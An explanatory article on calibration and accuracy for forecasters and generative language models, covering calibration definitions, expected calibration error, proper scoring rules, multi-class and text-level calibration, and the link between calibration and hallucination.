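# Calibration and Accuracy in Generative Models

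## What does it mean for a prediction to be calibrated?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid described a standard example, a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Accuracy is a separate measure of how often answers are right or how close forecasts come to what happened. Both ideas now apply to generative models, which produce whole answers by drawing them from a probability distribution. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model must produce errors, including hallucinations, which are plausible but false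 statements.

To state the definition exactly, write X for a case (a day, together with whatever the forecaster can observe about it), f(X) for the probability the forecaster assigns, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v

for every value v that the forecaster uses. The left side is the average outcome over all cases that receive the forecast v. Since outcomes are 0 or 1, this average is just the share of those days on which it rained.

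Calibration is measured by averaging over cases, so it depends on both the forecaster and the distribution of cases. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a predictor as calibrated "under the distribution" that supplies the cases. A predictor that is calibrated under one distribution may not be calibrated under another. Their example is a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the general population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, a group too small to noticeably affect the overall figures.

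Calibration describes a group of forecasts, so no single forecast can be calibrated or miscalibrated. Rain after a 30% forecast shows no mistake, since it should rain on three such days in ten. Two calibrated forecasters can give different figures for the same day, one 60% and the other 30%, because each figure describes a different group of days. *The calibration question* (1984) therefore treats calibration as a characteristic of a person's entire body of opinion. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example that one expects about 60 of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 to occur, and about 90 of 100 with a forecast of 0.9, but no one can tell from the forecasts which ones. Calibration needs only the forecasts and the record of what happened, not a "true" probability of rain for each day. Dawid doubted that different forecasters could agree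 on such a probability.

Knowing how many events will occur is already useful for decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 0.1 units of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 0.9. Someone who knew the best possible probability of rain should take the umbrella whenever it is 10% or more. Gopalan and Hu show that this rule is also best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast. With a miscalibrated forecast, the best threshold could be different. But calibration alone does not make forecasts good, since a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated. Dawid's theorem shows that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect his own forecasts to be calibrated.

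### Language models as forecasters

A language model assigns a probability p(r | c) to every possible response r, given a prompt c. There are far too many responses to list, so the model builds the distribution up one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one; a model may process "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

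p(r | c) = p(r₁ | c) × p(r₂ | c, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the system always picks the most likely token. Any claim about the calibration of sampled text therefore applies to a particular temperature.

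A base model is the product of the first stage of training, pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict text from a large collection. Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss,

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where p̂ is the model's distribution and the average runs over texts x from the training distribution. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the texts that actually turn up. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that earn a high score.

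A model answering yes-or-no questions is in the same position as the weather forecaster. If it is calibrated, "yes" should be correct for about 30% of the questions where it gives "yes" a 30% probability. Kalai and colleagues make the same comparison with Dawid's forecaster when they explain what calibration means for a language model.

### How to measure calibration

The usual tool for checking calibration is the reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of events against the forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. If a forecaster uses only a few round numbers, we can count how often the event happened after each one. But a statistical model may never give exactly the same probability twice, which leaves only one outcome for each forecast value. Analysts usually handle this by grouping similar forecasts into bins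 and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of events there.

Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. Its exact definition, as in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), is E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ], the average distance between the forecast and the frequency that goes with it. In practice researchers estimate it from bins, weighting each bin's gap by its share of the cases. Here is an invented record of 100 days:

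| Range of forecasts | Days | Average forecast | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of days × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 40 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 25–50% | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50–75% | 20 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 75–100% | 20 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.07, or seven percentage points. The forecasts were overconfident, since it rained more often than the lowest ones and less often than the high ones implied.

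The second row may look perfect only because errors within its bin cancel. Suppose its 20 days consist of ten with a forecast of 35%, of which five were rainy, and ten with a forecast of 45%, of which three were rainy. Each group is off by 15 points, but in opposite directions, so the combined bin shows no error. Splitting the bin raises the total from 0.07 to 0.10. However, the gaps revealed by the split could be noise, because with only ten days and a real rain chance of 35%, luck alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 15 points.

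In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) works out this trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. The tester checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast distribution, with a tenth of them in each tenth of it. In his example, the outcomes deviate from evenness in 50 small ripples, and the tester has 5,000 cases. Wide bins average out the ripples, so the model passes as calibrated, while very narrow bins hold too few cases to distinguish ripples from chance. If the chances of a false alarm and a miss are to add up to 0.1, his formula gives a maximum of 303 bins.

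The choice of bins changes results on real data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one summer of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Using bins with equal numbers of cases did not fix the instability. Their method chooses the bins algorithmically, assuming that the frequency of rain never falls as the forecast rises. Language models have a similar problem because the confidence figures they write out cluster on a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the measured calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, shifted by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins.

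Even without binning, a tiny change in a predictor's forecasts can greatly change its expected calibration error. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common cases, one that always has outcome 0 and one that always has outcome 1. A predictor that gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated. If its forecasts change to 49.99% and 50.01%, the exact expected calibration error rises from zero to almost one half, because each forecast value now corresponds to only one outcome. The binned estimate depends on the number of bins, since an odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin, where their errors cancel, and an even number separates them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that no estimator of the squared version of the error can be guaranteed to converge to the right value without assumptions about the predictor or the data. A reported calibration error is therefore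 best read alongside its binning scheme and sample size, and small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### Three meanings of accuracy

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means how often a model's most probable answer is right. For a generative model, one can also measure how often a sampled answer is right, which is more relevant to the errors users see when the system samples its responses. Kalai and colleagues define the error rate as the probability that a sampled response is invalid, averaged over prompts. If the model must always answer, sampled accuracy is one minus the error rate. This no longer holds if the model can abstain with a response such as "I don't know", because most benchmarks give an abstention zero points although it is not an error.

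A third sense of accuracy compares the whole forecast with the outcome. If it rains, a 90% forecast of rain is more accurate than a 60% forecast, and if it doesn't rain, it is less accurate, although both have the same top answer. The Brier score is the average over cases of the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is the outcome. Log loss is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, use "accuracy" in this sense. Williams and Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and Calibration*, hold that one assignment of probabilities is better than another when it is more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several ways to measure degrees of accuracy.

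A model's sampled answers can become more accurate while its calibration, Brier score and log loss get worse. For example, suppose a model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other on every yes-or-no question, and its top answer is correct 70% of the time. The model is calibrated, but a sampled answer is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because sampling sometimes draws the less likely answer. Its Brier score is 0.21 and its log loss, with natural logarithms, is 0.61. At temperature 0, the model always gives its top answer, so sampled accuracy rises to 70%, while top-answer accuracy stays at 70%. If each answer is then treated as a forecast of 100%, the model is no longer calibrated. Its Brier score worsens to 0.30, and its log loss becomes infinite because it gave zero probability to some answers that turned out to be correct.

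### Why some scores reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. The idea comes from meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier's 1950 paper with first posing the problem of designing a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

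A line of algebra shows why Brier's score works. Let q be the probability the forecaster really holds and p the one he states. He expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty about the weather, which his stated probability can't change. The first term is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest when he states what he believes. The expected log loss, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. Replacing the square with the plain distance |p − y| removes this property. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, which gives him an incentive to exaggerate.

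Sampled accuracy has this defect, because the chance that a sampled yes-or-no answer is right equals 1 − |p − y|. Scoring a model on single sampled answers thus favors putting all the probability on the top answer. Top-answer accuracy has a milder defect. Dimitriadis and colleagues classify the corresponding error as proper but not strictly proper, since it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls. A forecaster who believes 70% maximizes expected accuracy by stating 70%, but would do equally well by stating 51% or 99%.

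Williams and Pettigrew use a 1926 example from Frank Ramsey to connect proper scores back to frequencies. A tray holds m toadstools, k of them wholesome, and someone who cannot tell them apart must give each the same probability of being wholesome. Ramsey held that the best probability is k/m. Williams and Pettigrew prove that, among continuous measures of accuracy that add up over individual probabilities, the ones that agree with Ramsey are exactly those that strictly proper scoring rules generate.

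Strictly proper scoring rules all favor the right probabilities in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, so the choice of rule still matters. Language models train on log loss, which is one of these rules. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is the average log loss when each whole text is treated as one outcome. Over all possible distributions, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training text.

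## How does the definition change when there are many possible answers?

A rain forecast needs only one number, because the probability of rain also fixes the probability of a dry day. With three or more possible answers, a forecast is a list of probabilities. We can check the whole list against what happens, each answer separately, or only the most probable answer. Each check gives its own definition of calibration, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) works out how these definitions are related.

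With two outcomes, most of the definitions coincide, but checking only the top answer is still weaker. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on half of all days and a 30% chance on the other half, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Both forecasts are too low by 20 points. The forecaster still passes the top-answer check, because the top answer, "rain" in the first group and "dry" in the second, always has a probability of 70%, and it is right on 90% and 50% of the days, or 70% overall. This example contradicts *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019), which describes the top-answer check as equivalent to full calibration when there are two outcomes. Resin and colleagues also list the check as strictly weaker.

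### Six definitions

Let Y be the right answer, one of k possibilities, and let f(y) be the probability that the forecast f assigns to answer y. Let ŷ be the top answer and m its probability. The definitions below assume there are no ties for the top answer.

- Auto-calibration: P(Y = y | f) = f(y) for every answer y. Among all cases that receive the same list of probabilities, each answer is right as often as the list says.
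- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = y | f(y)) = f(y) for every answer y. Among all cases in which answer y receives 20%, it is right 20% of the time, whatever the rest of the list looked like.
- Class-wise confidence calibration: P(Y = ŷ | ŷ, m) = m. Among all cases with the same top answer at the same probability, that answer is right as often as its probability says.
- Confidence calibration: P(Y = ŷ | m) = m. This is the same check, except that it pools cases with different top answers.
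- Modal calibration: given ŷ, the likeliest value of Y is ŷ. Among all cases with the same top answer, no other answer is right as often.
- Marginal calibration: P(Y = y) = E[f(y)] for every answer y. Over all cases together, the average probability given to each answer equals its overall frequency.

Auto-calibration implies the other five kinds of calibration. Class-wise calibration implies marginal calibration, because averaging its condition over all values of f(y) gives the condition for marginal calibration. Class-wise confidence calibration implies confidence calibration in the same way. Resin and colleagues show with counterexamples that no other implications hold.

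Names for these notions vary in the machine-learning literature. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, call auto-calibration "canonical", and *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) calls it "strong". An influential 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues introduced confidence calibration as "perfect calibration", so a classifier described as "perfectly calibrated" may be calibrated only for its top answers. Other papers call confidence calibration "top-label calibration", but Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, use that name for class-wise confidence calibration. Some authors say "marginal" where Resin and colleagues say "class-wise". According to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), confidence calibration is by far the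 most used of these notions for problems with many classes.

### What the weaker definitions miss

Confidence calibration can hide large errors because it pools different answers. Gupta and Ramdas imagine a system that tells every patient their most likely disease, always with 60% confidence. It tells half of the patients that they have disease A, which is true for 20% of them, and the other half that they have disease B, which is true for all of them. The system is right for 60% of patients overall, so it is confidence calibrated, but its stated confidence is wrong for both groups.

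The same thing happens, less severely, with real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a standard set of images in ten classes. When its confidence in its top answer was between 50% and 60%, its average confidence of 54.5% nearly matched its overall accuracy. But its accuracy was only about 20% when it chose one particular class and about 90% when it chose another. Across four classifiers, Gupta and Ramdas often found that the expected calibration error was two to three times as large when they measured it separately for each top answer.

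Confidence calibration also does not test how a forecast divides the probability left over from its top answer. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two forecasts for a self-driving car's camera. Both give 90% to "no creature", but the first gives the remaining 10% to "person" and the second gives it to "animal". Confidence calibration does not distinguish them, although the car may need to act differently.

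Class-wise calibration covers every answer, but it can fail when a user adds probabilities together. Gopalan and colleagues describe someone who wants the probability that an image shows a cat or a dog. With labels attached, one of Resin and colleagues' examples shows how this can go wrong. Each row makes up a quarter of the cases:

| Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | Actual frequencies | Forecast for "cat or dog" | Actual frequency |
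|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each label is calibrated on its own. "Cat" is correct in 40% of the cases where the forecast gives it 40%, and in 20% of the cases where the forecast gives it 20% (the average of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4). But the forecasts for "cat or dog" move between 60% and 40% while the actual frequency stays at 50%.

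A forecaster can satisfy all five weaker definitions without being auto-calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a classifier with three answers and six equally common forecasts. When it forecasts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the actual frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), so the first answer is never right despite its 10% probability. Another forecast also gives the first answer 10%, but in those cases that answer is right 20% of the time. The errors cancel because the answer is right 10% of the time across the two forecasts.

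### When the top answer is not the likeliest one

Resin and colleagues give a simple example in which confidence calibration holds but the forecaster's top answer is not the most frequent one. The forecast is always (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the actual frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The top answer has a forecast probability of 40% and is right 40% of the time, so an expected calibration error based on top answers is exactly zero. But always choosing the second answer would be right 50% of the time. An answer sampled from the forecast is right only 34% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1).

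Modal calibration and marginal calibration both fail in this example. Modal calibration fails when the model chooses the wrong top answer, whereas confidence calibration fails when the probability of its top answer is wrong. The opposite failure is to choose the best answer but give it too high a probability. This happens when a calibrated model runs at temperature 0 and someone treats its answers as certain.

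Auto-calibration excludes both errors. Among cases that share a forecast, the actual frequencies equal the forecast probabilities, so the top answer is the most likely one. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023) write in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* that someone who receives an auto-calibrated forecast should use it "as is". Someone with more information about the case could still make a better forecast.

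### Calibration as indistinguishability

Another way to understand auto-calibration is to compare two records of the same cases. The first lists each forecast with the actual outcome. The second replaces each outcome with a random draw from the forecast. Gopalan and Hu show that, with two possible outcomes, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when the entries in both records follow the same distribution. Both records contain the same forecasts, so they can differ only in the outcomes that accompany a given forecast. In the second record, those outcomes follow the forecast by construction, so the distributions match exactly when the actual outcomes follow it too, which is what calibration requires. The same argument works for any number of possible answers, and the resulting condition is auto-calibration.

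The weaker definitions correspond to observers who see less of the records. For confidence calibration, the observer sees only the top probability and whether the top answer was right. For marginal calibration, the observer sees only the outcomes. Showing the observer facts about each case, such as a patient's medical history, strengthens the test and leads to multicalibration, which is calibration within many subgroups at once.

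Gopalan and colleagues use this idea to define a family of calibration errors:

max over w of | E[ Σ w(y, f) × (1[Y = y] − f(y)) ] |

Here the sum runs over all answers y, the term 1[Y = y] is 1 if y is right and 0 otherwise, and every w(y, f) lies between −1 and 1. The formula can be read as a betting game. The forecast sets the price f(y) of a ticket that pays 1 if y is right, and a bettor who sees the forecast buys or sells up to one ticket for each answer. The error is the largest average profit that any permitted strategy can make. If all strategies are permitted, a forecaster is auto-calibrated exactly when the bettor can't make a profit on average.

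In this example, the forecast is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The bettor should buy the second answer at 0.3, since it pays 0.5 on average, and sell the third at 0.3, since the bettor will pay out only 0.1 on average. The total profit averages 0.4 per case. A bettor who may bet only on the top answer breaks even, so confidence calibration, which checks only that answer, does not detect the problem.

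### Numerical outcomes

For numerical outcomes such as temperature, forecasters often use the probability integral transform, or PIT. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to y, and let Y be the value that occurred. The PIT is Z = F(Y). If a forecast gave 80% to temperatures up to 23°C and the temperature was 23°C, the PIT is 0.8.

If the outcome is a random draw from the forecast, Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which is the evenness that Kipnis's tester looks for. A forecaster is PIT calibrated if Z is uniform over all cases. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) notes that prediction intervals then contain the outcome as often as they should, so 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes. Overly narrow forecasts produce too many values of Z near 0 and 1, and overly wide ones produce too many in the middle.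 *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) measures this with the variance of Z, which is 1/12 for a uniform distribution and higher when forecasts are too narrow.

PIT calibration is weaker than auto-calibration because it requires Z to be uniform only over all cases pooled together, not within each group of cases that share a forecast. Gneiting and Resin proved with a small example that a forecaster can be both PIT calibrated and marginally calibrated without being auto-calibrated. In their example, the outcome is low, medium or high, and three forecasts are equally common. Since F rises in jumps when there are only a few possible values, Z is drawn at random from within the jump at Y.

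| Forecast (low, medium, high) | Actual frequencies | Z up to 0.25 | Z up to 0.5 | Z up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The averages in the bottom row are exactly those of a uniform distribution. But when the forecast gives "medium" a 50% chance, the outcome is medium 80% of the time.

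The PIT also depends on the order of the outcomes. Resin and colleagues point out that this forecaster fails the PIT test if the second and third outcomes swap places. This is a problem for answers such as names, which, unlike temperatures, have no natural order. The test also doesn't carry over directly to forecasts of several quantities at once. Knüppel and colleagues explain that Z is generally not uniform for such forecasts, even if the outcomes are drawn from them. Gneiting and Ranjan show that PIT calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent when there are only two outcomes.

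### Forecasts built from repeated samples

Many generative models make it easy to draw answers but hard to get their probabilities. A common solution is to draw several answers and use each answer's share of the draws as its forecast probability. Resin and colleagues examine the ideal version of this method, in which the n draws and the outcome all come independently from the same distribution G. The shares match G on average, so the forecast is marginally calibrated. But it isn't auto-calibrated, because the shares vary by chance between samples while the outcome always follows G. With a finite set of answers, the forecast fails even confidence calibration.

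For example, suppose every question has two possible answers, the first is right 70% of the time, and a model gives it exactly 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated. If someone draws five answers per question and takes the share of the more common one as the model's confidence, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| Share of the more common answer | How often this share occurs | How often that answer is right |
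|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 69% |
| 80% | 39% | 67% |
| 60% | 44% | 58% |

The average confidence is 75% and the average accuracy of the more common answer is 63%. The model therefore looks overconfident by 11 points (calculated before rounding), entirely because the sample is small. In practice, questions differ in difficulty, and a unanimous sample also suggests that the question is easy, so the size of the gap depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

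More draws reduce the sampling error. For an answer with probability p, the share of draws that give it typically deviates from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.7 is 20 points with five draws and 5 points with a hundred. Using this share instead of p raises the expected Brier score from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n), or from 0.21 to 0.252 with five draws. Rare answers are a particular problem, since one with a probability of 5% is missing from 20 draws about 36% of the time, and its estimated probability is then zero. Grouping answers with the same meaning, as semantic calibration does, leaves fewer distinct answers to estimate but does not remove the sampling error.

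Apparent overconfidence in such a study may therefore come from the model, the small number of draws, or both. For numerical outcomes, ranking the outcome among the draws separates the two. If the outcome and the n draws come from the same continuous distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With nine draws, it falls outside their range 20% of the time, although the shares of draws give this a probability of zero. Meteorologists have long plotted these ranks to check sets of simulated forecasts. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (Wang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2026) turns the rank into a PIT value, (N + V)/(n + 1), where N is the number of draws below the outcome and V is a random number between 0 and 1. For an ideal generator, this value is exactly uniform for any number of draws. The paper then uses the values from past cases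 to correct a generator's later forecasts.

### Stronger definitions are harder to check

Testing auto-calibration directly requires many cases with the same forecast, but the number of possible forecasts grows quickly with the number of answers. If all probabilities are multiples of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two answers, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Gupta and Ramdas consider auto-calibration infeasible to verify with as few as four or five answers.

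Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in general. They compare two worlds that use the same large set of very different forecasts. In the first world, every outcome is a fresh draw from its forecast, so the forecaster is auto-calibrated. In the second, the outcome is drawn at random the first time a forecast appears, and every later case with that forecast has the same outcome. The second forecaster is far from calibrated, but nobody can tell the worlds apart until some forecast appears twice. With N equally common forecasts, this takes about √N cases, for the same reason that a fairly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday. N can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, so the number of cases needed can too.

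Weaker checks need much less data and computing time. Confidence calibration takes a single reliability diagram and class-wise calibration takes one for each answer, while modal calibration needs only a table that counts how often each top answer occurs with each right answer. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a compromise that requires the total probability of every set of answers, such as all the animals, to be close to the prediction of some calibrated yes-or-no forecaster. For a fixed tolerance, the number of cases and the computing time grow only polynomially with the number of answers, although the exponent rises as the tolerance shrinks.

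Knüppel and colleagues instead reduce each forecast and its outcome to one number, such as the log loss. If the forecaster is auto-calibrated, the average log loss must equal the average that the forecasts imply. This test works for outcomes with many dimensions and readily detects forecasts that are too narrow. But a forecaster can pass it without being auto-calibrated. For example, the forecast (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) passes when the actual frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), because the second and third answers have the same forecast probability, so the log loss is the same whichever of them occurs.

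Resin and colleagues suggest checking confidence, modal and marginal calibration together as a practical approach. The last two would catch that forecaster. The six-forecast classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues would still pass all three, even though it gives 10% to an answer that is never right.

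## How is calibration defined for a model that writes text?

The definitions so far start from a list of possible answers, which is impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, and hardly any would appear twice in a test. A model can also word the same fact in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking for the capital of France, which a model might answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers split the probability, so each may be unlikely even when the model is almost certain to name Paris.

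Researchers have proposed several definitions of calibration for models that write text. The definitions differ in what they treat as an outcome (a token, a statement, a meaning or a whole text) and in what they compare the model's probabilities with.

### Token-level calibration

The simplest approach treats the model as a forecaster of the next token. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, define what they call full calibration:

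P(y* = y | p* = q) = q

Here y is the token that comes next in a human-written text, y* is a token sampled from the model at the same position, and p* is the probability that the model gave to y*. For the model to be calibrated, 20% of the tokens that receive a probability of 20% at any position must be the actual next token. Confidence calibration would check only the top token, but sampling can pick any token. Class-wise calibration would check each token separately, but most tokens are too rare for that. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. Pooling the tokens also made the measured error much less sensitive to the number of bins.

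Token-level calibration is informative for multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, but it is a weak requirement for longer text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out that trigram models, older language models that predict each token from only the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly write gibberish. They are calibrated because the probability they give a token is how often it followed the previous two in the training text.

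A pair of sentences from Kalai and colleagues illustrates the problem. Suppose that 60% of all texts read "She lost it and was completely out of her mind", and the other 40% are the same sentence with "He" and "his". A trigram model starts with "She" 60% of the time. By the time it reaches "out of", the first word is too far back to affect the forecast, so it gives "her" 60% and "his" 40%. Each of these forecasts is calibrated, since "her" does follow "out of" in 60% of texts. The probabilities of whole sentences are nevertheless wrong:

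| Sentence | Share of texts | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| She … her mind | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| She … his mind | 0 | 0.24 |
| He … her mind | 0 | 0.24 |
| He … his mind | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The model mixes up the pronouns in 48% of its sentences. Each forecast only has to be right on average over the positions that the model treats alike, and multiplying such averages does not generally give the right probability for a sentence.

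### Generative calibration

Kalai and Vempala define calibration for whole pieces of information instead. They assume that each document contains at most one statement, and they count all documents that express the same statement as one outcome. Let p(y) be the probability of statement y in the text from which the training data comes, and let g(y) be the probability that the model generates it. The model is calibrated to p if the statements can be divided into groups such that, for every statement y in a group B,

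g(y) = p(B) / |B|,

where p(B) is the total probability of the group in the text and |B| is the number of statements in it. The model may therefore spread probability evenly within a group, but each group must keep the total that it has in the text. An equivalent condition is

E[p(y) | g(y) = z] = z

for every z that the model uses. Among the statements that the model generates with probability z, the average probability in the text is also z. *Innovation* (2026) uses the same definition in a later theorem about hallucination.

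To measure departures from calibration, Kalai and Vempala use total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where S is any set of outcomes and the sum runs over all outcomes. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Miscalibration is the distance between g and a version of p that has been averaged within each group of statements with the same g(y). It simplifies to

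Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|,

where the sum runs over these groups. Here is an invented example with six statements and two models, g and h. Statements E and F are false and never appear in the text.

| Statement | Text, p | Model g | Model h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.450 |
| B (true) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.450 |
| C (true) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| D (true) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
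| E (false) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| F (false) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Each model assigns equal probabilities to A and B, and equal probabilities to the other four. In the text, A and B have a total probability of 0.8 and the other four have 0.2. Model g gives the two groups the same totals, so it is perfectly calibrated, although 10% of its output is false. Model h gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so its miscalibration is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, but only 5% of its output is false.

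A calibrated model can still give statements different probabilities from their frequencies in the text. The total variation distance between p and g is 0.2, because statements A, C and D together make up 70% of the text but only 50% of the model's output. A model that gives all six statements the same probability would also be calibrated.

This measure is as fragile as the exact expected calibration error. If tiny changes made g's six probabilities all different, each statement would form its own group, and miscalibration would jump from 0 to about 0.2. Kalai and Vempala therefore put statements with similar probabilities into bins. One of their methods gives each bin roughly the same share of the model's output. With enough bins, the resulting measure is zero exactly when the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala state this result without requiring enough bins, but with a single bin, the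 measure becomes the distance between g and a uniform distribution, which is 0.47 for the calibrated model in the table.

The main practical problem is computing g(y), which sums the probabilities of every possible wording of a statement. Kalai and Vempala consider this intractable for many models and suggest experiments on artificial data in which each fact has one standard wording. Real statements also overlap. In their example, a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday also implies the different statement that she has eaten there at some point. They reprint OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 but note that these come from a multiple-choice test and do not measure generative calibration.

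### Calibration at a single threshold

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues need only a much weaker condition, which checks one threshold. Let 𝓔 be the set of plausible but erroneous outputs, let |𝓔| be their number, and let A be the set of outputs to which the model p̂ gives a probability above 1/|𝓔|. The calibration gap is

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|,

the difference between how often the model produces outputs from A and how often they occur in the training distribution. In terms of weather forecasts, this is like checking only the days with a forecast above some fixed percentage, whereas Dawid's definition checks every percentage separately.

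With prompts, an output becomes a pair of a prompt c and a response r. Different prompts can have different numbers of erroneous responses |𝓔_c|, so the threshold uses the smallest of these numbers:

A = {(c, r) : p̂(r | c) > 1 / min |𝓔_c|}

The gap δ is again |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where both probabilities are averaged over the same distribution of prompts. The version without prompts is the special case in which the prompt is always empty.

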